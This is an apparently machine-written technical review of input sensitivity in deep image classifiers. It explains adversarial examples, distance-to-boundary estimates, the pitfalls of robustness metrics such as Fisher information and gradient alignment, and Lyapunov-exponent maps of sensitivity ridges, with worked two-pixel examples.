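# Sensitivity landscapes of deep networks and adversarial vulnerability

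## What local sensitivity is and how adversarial examples exploit it

A deep neural network is a function with many layers and many adjustable values, called weights, which are learned from examples. An image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a class, such as "whale" or "turtle". Its sensitivity at a given image is how much its output changes per unit of small change in the image. Sensitivity depends on the direction of the change. Brightening the whole image slightly may barely affect the output, while a faint pattern of the same magnitude changes the class. The network's sensitivity landscape is its sensitivity as a function over input space, the space of all possible inputs.

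Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017), a review of the geometry of the problem, shows a photograph that a then state-of-the-art network classifies as a whale and, after a barely visible change, as a turtle. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two well-known networks of the time, the review puts the average change needed to cause an error at about a hundredth of the size of a natural image.

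### Logits, margin and Jacobian

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. Training reduces the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the largest other logit. It is zero on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes.

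Suppose an image has only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and a network computes the logits $3a + b$ for "cat" and $-3a + b$ for "dog". At $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the logits are 1.1 and −0.1, so the network classifies the image as "cat" with a margin of 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 77% and a loss of 0.26. Increasing $a$ by one unit raises the cat logit by 3 and lowers the dog logit by 3. Increasing $b$ raises both logits equally and does not change the margin. An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one output quantity with respect to each input coordinate, so the input gradient of the margin is $(6, 0)$. The decision boundary is the line $a = 0$, at a distance of 0.2 from the image.

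The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate, in this case two-by-two. It maps a very small circle of changes around the input to an ellipse in the plane of the two logits, stretching the circle by a factor of 4.24 along one axis and 1.41 along the other. These stretch factors are the singular values, and the largest is the greatest sensitivity in any direction when input and output changes are both measured by Euclidean length. The $b$ direction has the singular value 1.41 but can't change the answer, because it moves both logits equally. High output sensitivity is therefore dangerous only to the extent that it changes the margin.

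A deep network's Jacobian varies with the input, and most of its singular values can be tiny. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each represented by 3,072 numbers. For the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer, typically only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero, and over 99.5% were effectively zero. Near such an image, the network is nearly flat in almost every direction and steep in a handful. The paper also proves that the norm of the loss's input gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest of these singular values times the norm of the final layer's weights. A steep loss therefore requires at least one steep direction in the preceding layers.

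### What counts as an adversarial example

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example for an input $x$ with correct class $y$ as a point $x + \delta$ that the network does not assign to $y$, where the size of $\delta$ is at most a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Size is measured by a norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Neither norm perfectly models what people notice, as Zhao points out, but each gives a precise, testable claim.

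Attackers also differ in what they know. A taxonomy by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and "black-box" for attacks with little or no such knowledge, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attackers can compute input gradients directly. Black-box attackers have to estimate them from queries, or build an adversarial example on another network and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. Testers assume full knowledge, though it is often unrealistic, to learn how the system performs in the worst case.

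Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, since leaving the input alone is always within the perturbation budget. Because nobody can try every perturbation, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack could lower the measurement.

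A classifier can be perfectly accurate on clean images and still be easy to fool. Fawzi and colleagues describe a toy task of telling vertical stripes from horizontal ones, in which every pixel is also imperceptibly brighter in the vertical images and darker by the same amount in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can ignore the stripes and classify every image correctly by brightness alone, but a tiny uniform shift in brightness will then fool it on any image. A classifier that used the stripes' orientation would be just as accurate on clean images, but an attacker would have to redraw the stripes to fool it.

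### The 2013 discovery and the linear explanation

According to NIST's history, two groups showed in 2004 that small edits to messages could get past linear spam filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method that year. Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that kept all pixels in their legal range and made the network return a wrong class of their choosing. With changes too faint to see, they could make AlexNet, an image network from 2012, classify photographs of quite different things as ostriches. The altered images often fooled other networks as well, including ones with a different architecture or different training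 images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which might leave odd pockets of error scattered through input space. An ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that size. But many such changes can add up in a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker changes each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The L-infinity size of the change stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, while its effect on the score grows with $n$ as long as $m$ does not shrink to compensate.

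It helps to put numbers in. Take a two-class linear classifier for images of CIFAR-10's size, with 3,072 inputs, and let every weight be plus or minus 0.01. The budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, about 0.031. The worst perturbation moves every input by the full budget in the harmful direction, and the score shifts by

$$0.0314 \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. Every input still moves by the full budget, so the perturbation is exactly as large in both norms, but most of the contributions cancel. What remains is typically

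$$0.0314 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017.$$

The ratio is about 55, the square root of 3,072. An image with a margin of 0.5 would fall to the worst perturbation with room to spare, whereas random signs would have to produce a shift nearly 29 times their typical size, which in practice never happens. This is why a network can look perfectly stable under random noise and still be fragile. Fawzi and colleagues report the same square-root law for L2 distances: with high probability, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is on the order of the square root of the dimension times the distance in the worst one. (For L-infinity budgets the full factor of 55 needs weights of equal magnitude. If a few large weights dominate, the gap is smaller.)

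Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that treats the loss as linear and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of the loss's input gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate of a maxout network, which has piecewise-linear units, to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. On a photograph, $\epsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer.

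They also tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs perturbed by an attack on its current weights. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for random signs and 90.4% for uniform noise, much as the coin-toss calculation would suggest. The 17.9% is less reassuring than it looks, because the test used the same quick attack as the training, and the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was fooled.

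The success of a linear attack does not prove that networks are linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network. There are also competing explanations of why the steep directions exist. The argument that many small contributions add up to a large change still holds, provided that the slopes do not change too much over the short distance between the two images.

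### The first-order distance rule

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how far any input is from the decision boundary. Write $g(x)$ for the margin and $\nabla g(x)$ for its input gradient. For a small change $\delta$,

$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker wants to bring the right-hand side to zero with the smallest possible $\delta$. So the question becomes how much a change of size $r$ can lower the margin. By Hölder's inequality the most it can achieve is $r$ times the dual norm of the gradient. Setting that equal to the margin and solving for $r$ gives

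$$\text{distance to the boundary} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert_q}.$$

The subscript $q$ marks the dual norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$ when the attacker's budget uses the $L_p$ norm. The dual norm of the gradient measures the steepness an attacker can use within that budget. An L-infinity budget limits only the largest change to any input, so the attacker changes every input. The steepness is then the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives, which is the L1 norm of the gradient. With an L2 budget, the best move is straight along the gradient, and the dual norm is also L2. An L1 budget limits the total change, so the attacker does best by changing only the inputs with the largest derivative.

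For the linear classifier above and an image with a margin of 0.5, the rule is exact if one ignores the legal range of pixel values:

| Budget norm | Dual norm | Size of the gradient in the dual norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | 30.72 | 0.016, or about 4/255 |
| L2 | L2 | 0.554 | 0.90 |
| L1 | L-infinity | 0.01 | 50 |

All three distances describe the same image and classifier. Robustness figures measured in different norms cannot be compared.

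Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derived the rule for deep networks because the exact distance is intractable to compute. (They also use "margin" for the distance in input space, as many authors do; here it always means the difference in logits.) Their version treats each rival class separately, which matters because the second-ranked class may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose the second-ranked class trails by 1.0 and the relevant gradient has dual norm 2, so that its boundary is about 0.5 away. If the third-ranked class trails by 1.5 with a gradient of dual norm 6, its boundary is about 0.25 away. A careful estimate therefore takes the minimum distance over all rivals.

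For a deep network, the rule is approximate, and its error depends on how fast the gradient changes along the path. *Neural Expansion* gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in a single direction. If the linear approximation of the logits is off by less than $\delta$ along the path (here a number, not the perturbation), the distance is at least the margin minus $\delta$, divided by the sum of the absolute rates at which the logits change. When $\delta$ is as large as the margin, the bound guarantees nothing.

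### High sensitivity, small margin, or both

The distance rule divides the margin by the gradient's dual norm, so an input can be vulnerable because its margin is small or because its gradient is large. With the same L-infinity budget of 8/255, an image with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of dual norm 30.72 is within reach of an attack, at about 4/255 from the boundary. Raising the margin to 3 increases the distance to about 25/255, which is outside the budget. If the gradient norm then grows to 150, the distance drops to about 5/255, and the image is nearly as easy to attack as the first despite having six times the margin. An image with both a small margin and a steep gradient is even closer to the boundary.

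Looking at the margin or its gradient alone can also mislead. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both ten times as large. The network's confidence becomes much higher and its measured sensitivity increases tenfold, but the decision boundary and the adversarial examples stay the same. Ranking inputs by raw sensitivity therefore only shows where the margin changes fastest, and some of the highest-ranked inputs will be far from any boundary.

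### The landscape over inputs and the loss landscape over weights

In research on training, "loss landscape" usually means the loss as a function of the weights, with the training data held fixed. Training moves downhill on that surface. The sensitivity landscape is instead defined over the input pixels, with the network's weights held fixed. For example, the derivative of a linear score with respect to a weight is the value of the matching input, while its derivative with respect to an input is the matching weight.

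Sensitivity to the input is easily confused with sensitivity to the weights, because both involve the loss and both are commonly described as "flat" or "sharp". *Neural Expansion*, for example, connects input directions with small singular values to research on flat minima, which concerns flatness over the weights, but its bound limits only the gradient with respect to the input. A network may be in a wide, flat minimum of the training loss while its loss still changes steeply in some input directions around most inputs, so evidence of flatness over the weights does not establish robustness to changes in the image.

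## Measuring sensitivity at a single input

Two people can correctly measure the sensitivity of one network at one image and get numbers that differ by a factor of more than a billion, because they differentiated different outputs or used different norms, pixel scales or directions. The effect of each choice is easiest to see in an affine network, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula.

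Take an image with two pixels, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, and a network with the logits $3a + b$ and $a - 2b$. The logits are 3.2 and 0.6, so the network predicts the first class with a margin of 2.6. The margin is $2a + 3b$, so its input gradient is $(2, 3)$ everywhere. If the pixels may take any value, the decision boundary is $2.6/\sqrt{13} = 0.721$ away in the L2 norm and $2.6/5 = 0.52$ away in the L-infinity norm. A measure of vulnerability should be consistent with these two distances.

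### Margin, loss or probability

With two classes, the input gradient of the loss is the margin gradient multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class. That probability is 0.069 here, so the loss gradient has an L2 length of 0.25, against 3.61 for the margin gradient. The gradient of the predicted class's probability is the margin gradient times both probabilities, with a length of 0.23. All three gradients are parallel to $(2, 3)$, so an attacker could use any of them to find the direction to the boundary, but only the margin gradient's length gives the distance.

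Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the boundary where it was, but the wrong class then has a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and the length of the loss gradient drops from 0.25 to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Judged by its loss gradient, the second network is a billion times less sensitive, although the same perturbations fool both. This is a simple form of gradient masking, in which input gradients are tiny although adversarial examples are no further away. Rounding makes it worse, because in 32-bit arithmetic $1 - 5 \times 10^{-12}$ is exactly 1, and part of the gradient vanishes.

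With more than two classes, the loss gradient mixes the directions towards all the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. Scaling up the logits shifts nearly all the weight to the runner-up, so the loss gradient can change direction as well as length. The distance rule avoids this problem if it treats each rival separately. The loss is useful where no margin exists, such as for a model that answers in free text. The probabilities are the right output to measure if somebody will act on them directly.

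### Norm and input scale

The choice of norm can change which of two images looks more vulnerable. Suppose a second image, on another network, also has a margin of 2.6 but has the gradient $(4, 0)$. Its boundary is 0.65 away in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. The first image's boundary is 0.721 away in L2 and 0.52 away in L-infinity, so the second image is easier to attack under an L2 budget, but the first is easier under an L-infinity budget, which lets an attacker change both of its pixels by the full amount.

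Input scale matters in a similar way. A derivative with respect to pixel values from 0 to 255 is 255 times smaller than one with respect to values from 0 to 1. Many image pipelines also subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If that standard deviation is 0.25, the gradient with respect to the normalized input is a quarter of the gradient with respect to the pixels. Neither conversion causes a problem if the perturbation budget is rescaled by the same factor as the input.

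Rescaling inputs by different amounts is more serious, because it changes the direction of the shortest L2 path to the boundary. If we record $b$ in tenths, so that its value is 2 instead of 0.2, the margin gradient becomes $(2, 0.3)$. The shortest path then changes almost only $a$, whereas before it changed mostly $b$. Image pixels share a unit, but for a table of ages and incomes, someone has to decide how many years count as much as a thousand dollars.

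Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, object to the Jacobian norm because it depends on the input units, and propose a measure that stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of those units. They divide the squared change in a chosen quantity, such as the loss, by the squared distance that the output probabilities move, and take the largest ratio over all input directions. Changing the units affects both parts of the ratio equally, so the effect cancels.

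Unfortunately the slope cancels too. In the two-pixel example the measure is $0.069/0.931 = 0.074$, or $e^{-2.6}$, and it would be the same for any other nonzero gradient with the same margin. With more classes, the measure for the loss on a class with probability $p$ is $(1-p)/p$, provided that the logits' gradients are linearly independent and the perturbation may change the whole image. So it measures confidence. This fits Shu and Zhu's use of it to pick out odd training images, since many of the highest-scoring ones were hard even for people to recognise. It can't give a distance in pixel units, which are the units of an attacker's budget.

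### The worst direction and the average one

The Jacobian of the example has rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. Its largest singular value is 3.19, along the direction $(1, 0.19)$. The shortest path to the boundary lies at 45 degrees to this line. A unit step along $(1, 0.19)$ raises the first logit by 3.14 and the second by 0.60. The margin is the difference between the logits, so the rise they share does not change it. An attacker moving in the opposite direction would reach the boundary after 1.03 units, 42% further than by the shortest path.

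The largest singular value does still limit the damage. The margin is a difference of two logits, so its gradient can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ times 3.19, or 4.52. For this network that puts the boundary at least 0.58 away, a correct but pessimistic figure. (The logarithm of the same singular value, divided by the number of layers, is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent.)

The Frobenius norm measures average sensitivity. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, here $\sqrt{15} = 3.87$. If we add independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ to every pixel, the expected squared change in the logits is $15s^2$. For a real image, the logits can barely change under random noise but change a lot under a worst-case perturbation of the same size.

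Researchers first studied average sensitivity to explain why large networks do well on new data. For *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks, and nearly all those they kept classified every training image correctly. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities over test images, and compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Networks with a smaller average norm had a smaller gap on every image dataset they tried. Four changes that improve generalisation also lowered the norm: using true instead of random labels, augmenting the data, using ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), and training on small batches.

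They also measured sensitivity along ellipses in input space that passed through three training images of digits. Sensitivity dropped near the digits and rose between them, while on random ellipses far from any data it stayed uniform. Sensitivity at random inputs is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity at real images.

These results don't show that a network with low average sensitivity resists attack, and Novak and colleagues note that adversarial examples involve much more specific perturbations. Their choice of output also matters here, because the Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks whenever the network is confident. It predicted generalisation better than the Jacobian of the logits, but some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images because the network was confidently wrong about them.

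### Procedures and their costs

Backpropagation gives the exact input gradient of one output quantity. The network first processes the image and stores the intermediate values of every layer. The backward pass then starts from the derivative of the chosen quantity with respect to the logits and multiplies by the transposed Jacobian of each layer, from last to first. For the margin in the example, the starting vector is $(1, -1)$ and one multiplication gives $(2, 3)$. The whole computation takes a small multiple of the compute needed for one ordinary evaluation, however many pixels there are. Random components such as dropout should be off so that the gradient is that of the deployed network.

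The full Jacobian takes one backward pass per logit. That is cheap for ten classes but not for a thousand, or for a hidden layer with many units. Power iteration finds the largest singular value without building the matrix:

1. Choose a starting direction $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $Jv$, the rate at which the outputs change along $v$. Its length is the current estimate.
3. Send $Jv$ back through the network to get $J^{\top}Jv$, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the next $v$.

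Starting from $(1, 0)$, the estimates in the example are 3.162, 3.186 and 3.191, against a true value of 3.193. They approach it from below, so stopping early underestimates the network's sensitivity. The direction converges slowly if the two largest singular values are close. Anyone who needs only the steepest direction for the margin can get it from a single backward pass, without iterating.

Without access to the network's internals, one can estimate slopes by finite differences. The central difference in a direction $u$ is

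$$\frac{g(x + hu) - g(x - hu)}{2h},$$

which takes two queries. A full gradient needs two queries per input, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The step $h$ has to be small enough for the function to be nearly straight over it and large enough for the difference to survive rounding. In the example, any step gives the exact slope of the margin. The top probability of the ten-times-scaled network is a bad choice, because an interface that rounds to a few decimals will return 1 for both queries. The difference between the logarithms of the two class probabilities recovers the margin, but only if the interface reports $5 \times 10^{-12}$ as something other than zero.

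Measuring curvature, or how fast the input gradient changes, requires second derivatives. The matrix of all second derivatives is the Hessian. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has more than 22 billion entries, so in practice nobody computes it in full. A Hessian-vector product gives the change of the gradient along one direction $v$. To compute it, one takes the dot product of the gradient with $v$, which is a single number, and backpropagates through that number. This takes roughly as much computation as two gradients. Subtracting the gradients at two nearby inputs gives an approximation with a similar amount of computation. Power iteration on these products finds the direction of greatest curvature.

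| Quantity | Procedure | Cost at one input | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the margin | Backpropagation | One forward and one backward pass | (2, 3) |
| All slopes of all logits | Backpropagation | One backward pass per logit | Rows (3, 1) and (1, −2) |
| Largest singular value | Power iteration | One product with $J$ and one with $J^{\top}$ per round | 3.19 |
| Gradient from queries alone | Central differences | Two queries per input | (2, 3) |
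| Curvature of the loss in one direction | Hessian-vector product | About two gradients | 0.84 along (2, 3) |

The choice of function matters for curvature too. In the example, the margin has no curvature and the boundary is a straight line, but the loss has a curvature of 0.84 along $(2, 3)$, all of which comes from converting logits to probabilities. In ReLU networks, the Hessian can fail to capture bends in the margin. These networks are linear within each piece of input space, so the Hessian of the margin is exactly zero inside a piece, and a Hessian-vector product returns zero even if the gradient changes sharply at the next edge. Differences of gradients over a step as long as the perturbation budget will capture those changes.

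### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix combines the slopes of all the classes into one measure of how fast the predicted probabilities change. For an input $x$ with class probabilities $p_k$, it is

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k \, \nabla \log p_k \, (\nabla \log p_k)^{\top},$$

with all gradients taken with respect to the input. (Statisticians usually take them with respect to a model's parameters.) For a small perturbation $\delta$, the quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The spectral norm of $F$, its largest eigenvalue, therefore gives the fastest change in the network's predictions, and the matching eigenvector gives the direction.

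$F$ has as many rows and columns as the image has input values, but its rank is below the number of classes because the probabilities sum to one. In the example, it has rank one and equals 0.064 times the outer product of $(2, 3)$ with itself. Its spectral norm is 0.84, and its top eigenvector points straight at the boundary. The Jacobian's top direction was 45 degrees off. The Fisher matrix does better here because it is unaffected by a shared rise in the logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

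*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the spectral norm as a robustness score that can be computed without an attack. The score averages either the norm or its reciprocal over a set of images. Since $F = J^{\top}BJ$, where $B$ depends only on the probabilities, the paper also bounds the norm by $2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)$ times the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value. The main statement of the theorem omits the factor of 2, but the factor is necessary, because without it the bound in the example would be 0.66, below the true value of 0.84.

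The low rank of $F$ keeps the calculation manageable. One backward pass per class gives the gradients, and a small matrix with one row per class has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $F$. Zhang and colleagues timed the eigenvalue calculation on random matrices, excluding the backward passes. A direct solution took 1.6 milliseconds for ten classes and 30 seconds for 10,000, while power iteration took 1.4 seconds for 10,000.

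They also tried random directions and kept the largest value. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 directions, the estimate from $F$ itself missed the true norm by at least 97%. Sampling from the small matrix cut the error to 14% for ten classes, but it was still 74% for a thousand. Their version for networks that can only be queried has to sample in pixel space, so its estimates can be far too low. For a set of chest X-rays, it returned 0.0056, while the calculation from gradients gave 5.95. Both methods still ranked that dataset and CIFAR-100 in the same order.

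The main experiments used three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and DenseNet121) and one vision transformer, ViT-B-16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the reciprocal of the norm correlated with a robustness measure based on the size of the gradient at the same image, with Pearson correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 and rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. These figures show that two measures of local slope agree, but they don't show how well either one predicts the success of attacks.

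The comparison with attacks is based on only a few networks. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for the four networks after adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that looks for small perturbations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small gradient steps, here 20, while keeping the perturbation within a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
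|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The transformer is less sensitive than ResNet18 by mean norm, but both attacks succeed against it more often. Averaging the reciprocals of the norms reverses this ranking and matches the Carlini–Wagner order, so the ranking depends on how the same numbers are averaged. A large drop in the mean norm also doesn't guarantee robustness. Adversarial training cut ResNet18's mean norm by about two thirds, from 2.38 to 0.82 in a separate sample, but PGD still succeeded on 87% of the images.

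A more basic problem is that the score can improve without the boundary moving, as the scaling example shows. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers the Fisher norm from 0.84 to about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, which raises the reciprocal from 1.2 to 150 million. Dividing the logits by ten also lowers the norm, to 0.03, because the probabilities then barely respond to changes in the input. This example contradicts Zhang and colleagues' treatment of high confidence as a sign of a stable region.

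The quadratic approximation also fails at the distance of the decision boundary. In the scaled network, it predicts a divergence of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ between the image and the nearest boundary point, but the true value is 0.69. The Fisher norm is therefore a reasonable measure of how the predicted probabilities respond to very small changes in the input, but the margin divided by its gradient norm is a better starting point for comparing the robustness of networks with different confidence levels.

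### Where in the image the sensitivity lies

Another approach is to examine the gradient's pattern instead of its length. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that robust networks are sensitive along the visible structure of an image, such as the outline of an object, while fragile networks have scattered sensitivity. Their score, structural gradient alignment, requires one input gradient per image and uses the network's prediction as the label if the image has none.

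The method keeps only the signs of the gradient, either for all pixels or only for those with the larger values, and turns them into a grey image. It smooths this image and the original photograph in the same way, extracts the strongest edges from both, and measures how well the two edge maps match. The network's score is the average match over a few images.

Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number does not change the score if the method keeps all the signs or a fixed percentage of the largest entries. Such a score passes the logit-scaling test with two classes. With more classes it may shift somewhat, because scaling the logits changes how the loss gradient weights the rival classes. Some settings fail the test because they discard every entry below an absolute threshold. The lowest available threshold is $10^{-6}$, so a gradient of $2 \times 10^{-10}$ would produce a blank map.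 One of the two preset configurations uses an absolute threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 38 models in four groups: image classifiers for L2 attacks, image classifiers for L-infinity attacks, models that match images with text, and models that answer questions about images. Each test used ten faces or ten scenes, unrelated to the models' tasks. They measured how often the score ranked a pair of models in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did, where guessing would give 50%. With settings chosen without knowledge of the attack results, agreement averaged 83.7%, or 78.3% with a single image.

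| Models | Pairs | Alignment, faces / scenes | Margin over gradient norm, faces / scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, L2 | 78 | 97% / 96% | 86% / 89% |
| Classifiers, L-infinity | 91 | 87% / 87% | 72% / 80% |
| Image–text matching | 21 | 80% / 77% | 78% / 71% |
| Question answering | 10 | 76% / 70% | 63% / 56% |

The 97% figure is partly due to easy comparisons. Twelve of the thirteen models in that group are ResNets from one study, adversarially trained at four different strengths, and the thirteenth had no adversarial training. The question-answering group has only five models, and its margin was an improvised substitute because free text has no runner-up class. The fairest comparison is probably among the L-infinity classifiers, where the alignment score is still clearly ahead.

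To check that the pattern matters, Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient values without changing the values. Average agreement fell from 84% to 62%. However, the alignment score usually placed one image–text model, ViT-L-14_TeCoA4, fifth of seven, although it came first under PGD.

The method's speed makes it attractive for a first screening. Ranking the 14 L-infinity classifiers took about 18 seconds on one H100 processor, whereas running AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on just one of them took 5.4 hours for 1,000 images. But nearly all the models in the study were adversarially trained, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method can distinguish between ordinary networks. The score is also not measured in units of distance. It can help in choosing which of two models to attack first, but it does not show how large a perturbation would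 change the answer for a particular image, or guarantee that no such perturbation exists.

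## Mapping ridges of high sensitivity across input space

A measurement at one input does not show the sensitivity at nearby inputs, which an attacker may reach by making a small change. Measuring at many inputs and plotting the results gives a map of sensitivity. In small classifiers, such maps often contain ridges, which are lines (or surfaces, when the input has more than two dimensions) along which sensitivity is locally greatest. These ridges tend to follow the decision boundary. The method comes from the study of dynamical systems. Researchers in fluid mechanics use the same kind of map to find lines in a flow that strongly repel the particles on either side.

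### Layers as time steps

A fluid particle moves through time in steps, and an image moves through a network layer by layer. Suppose that layer $\ell$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and then applies an activation function to each unit. A very small change is multiplied by $W_\ell$ and then by $D_\ell$, a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at the current values. Over $L$ layers, the Jacobian is therefore

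$$J(x) = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1.$$

The weights are the same for every input, but the slopes in $D_\ell$ depend on $x$, so the sensitivity varies across input space. The maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithmic growth per layer in the worst direction:

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L} \ln \sigma_{\max}(J) = \frac{1}{2L} \ln \rho_{\max}(J^{\top}J).$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. A positive exponent means that at least one small change to the input grows as it passes through the network, and a negative one means that all small changes shrink. The eigenvector for $\rho_{\max}$ is the input direction in which a small change grows most.

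The second form needs the factor of one half because the eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ are the squares of the singular values. In a continuous model, the running time $t$ replaces $L$, so the factor becomes $1/(2t)$. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) define the exponent correctly through the Jacobian's norm but omit the half in a later formula that uses the eigenvalue. For a four-layer network with a stretch of 16, the exponent is 0.69. Without the half, the formula gives 1.39, which is the exponent for a stretch of 256.

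The exponent of the whole network can be lower than the average of its layers' exponents, because strong stretching compounds across layers only if the directions line up. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 3 and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and stretches the second by 3. Each layer alone has an exponent of 1.10, but together they stretch both coordinates by only 1.5, for an exponent of 0.20.

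A chain of single-unit layers shows how a ridge forms. Each layer computes $\tanh(2x)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the sign of the final value determines the class. The decision boundary is at $x = 0$, where each layer doubles a small change. An input of 0.5 moves towards 0.96 as it passes through the layers. The function is nearly flat there, so each later layer shrinks a small change to about a sixth of its size.

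| Input | Stretch after 4 layers | Stretch after 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.0027 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.000008 |

Adding layers makes the ridge higher and narrower. The input 0.1 is still on the ridge's slope with four layers, but with eight it lies in the low, flat region beside the ridge.

In deep learning, Lyapunov exponents were first applied to random networks, which have no such ridges. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated how much a typical small change grows per layer in a very wide network with random weights. Nearby inputs converge if the weights are small relative to the biases, and separate, as in a chaotic system, if the weights are large enough. The chaos is called "transient" because the separation stops at the last layer. In the wide limit, the length of the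 signal and the growth factor each settle within a few layers to a value that is the same for every input. Any ridges in a trained network of this kind must therefore come from training or from its limited width.

### Computing a map

For a network with two inputs, the procedure is simple:

1. Lay a grid over the region of interest.
2. Run each grid point through the network, record the slope of every unit, and multiply the layer matrices to get the Jacobian.
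3. Compute its largest singular value, take the logarithm and divide by the number of layers.
4. Colour each grid point by the result, and draw the direction of greatest stretching as a short line.

To compare networks of different depths, it is better to skip the division in the third step and plot the total logarithmic stretch. Both ridge studies described below stop the calculation before the output layer, so their maps show the sensitivity of the last hidden representation, not that of the margin.

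A grid of 400 by 400 points needs 160,000 Jacobians, which is manageable for a small network. A grid over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit is impossible, since even two values per pixel would give about $10^{236}$ points. One alternative is to map a flat slice through a few images. Another is to compute the exponent only at real images, using the full Jacobian, then plot the images in a two-dimensional projection and colour each by its exponent. The colours are exact, but distances in the plot are not distances in input space, and the exponent between the images remains unknown.

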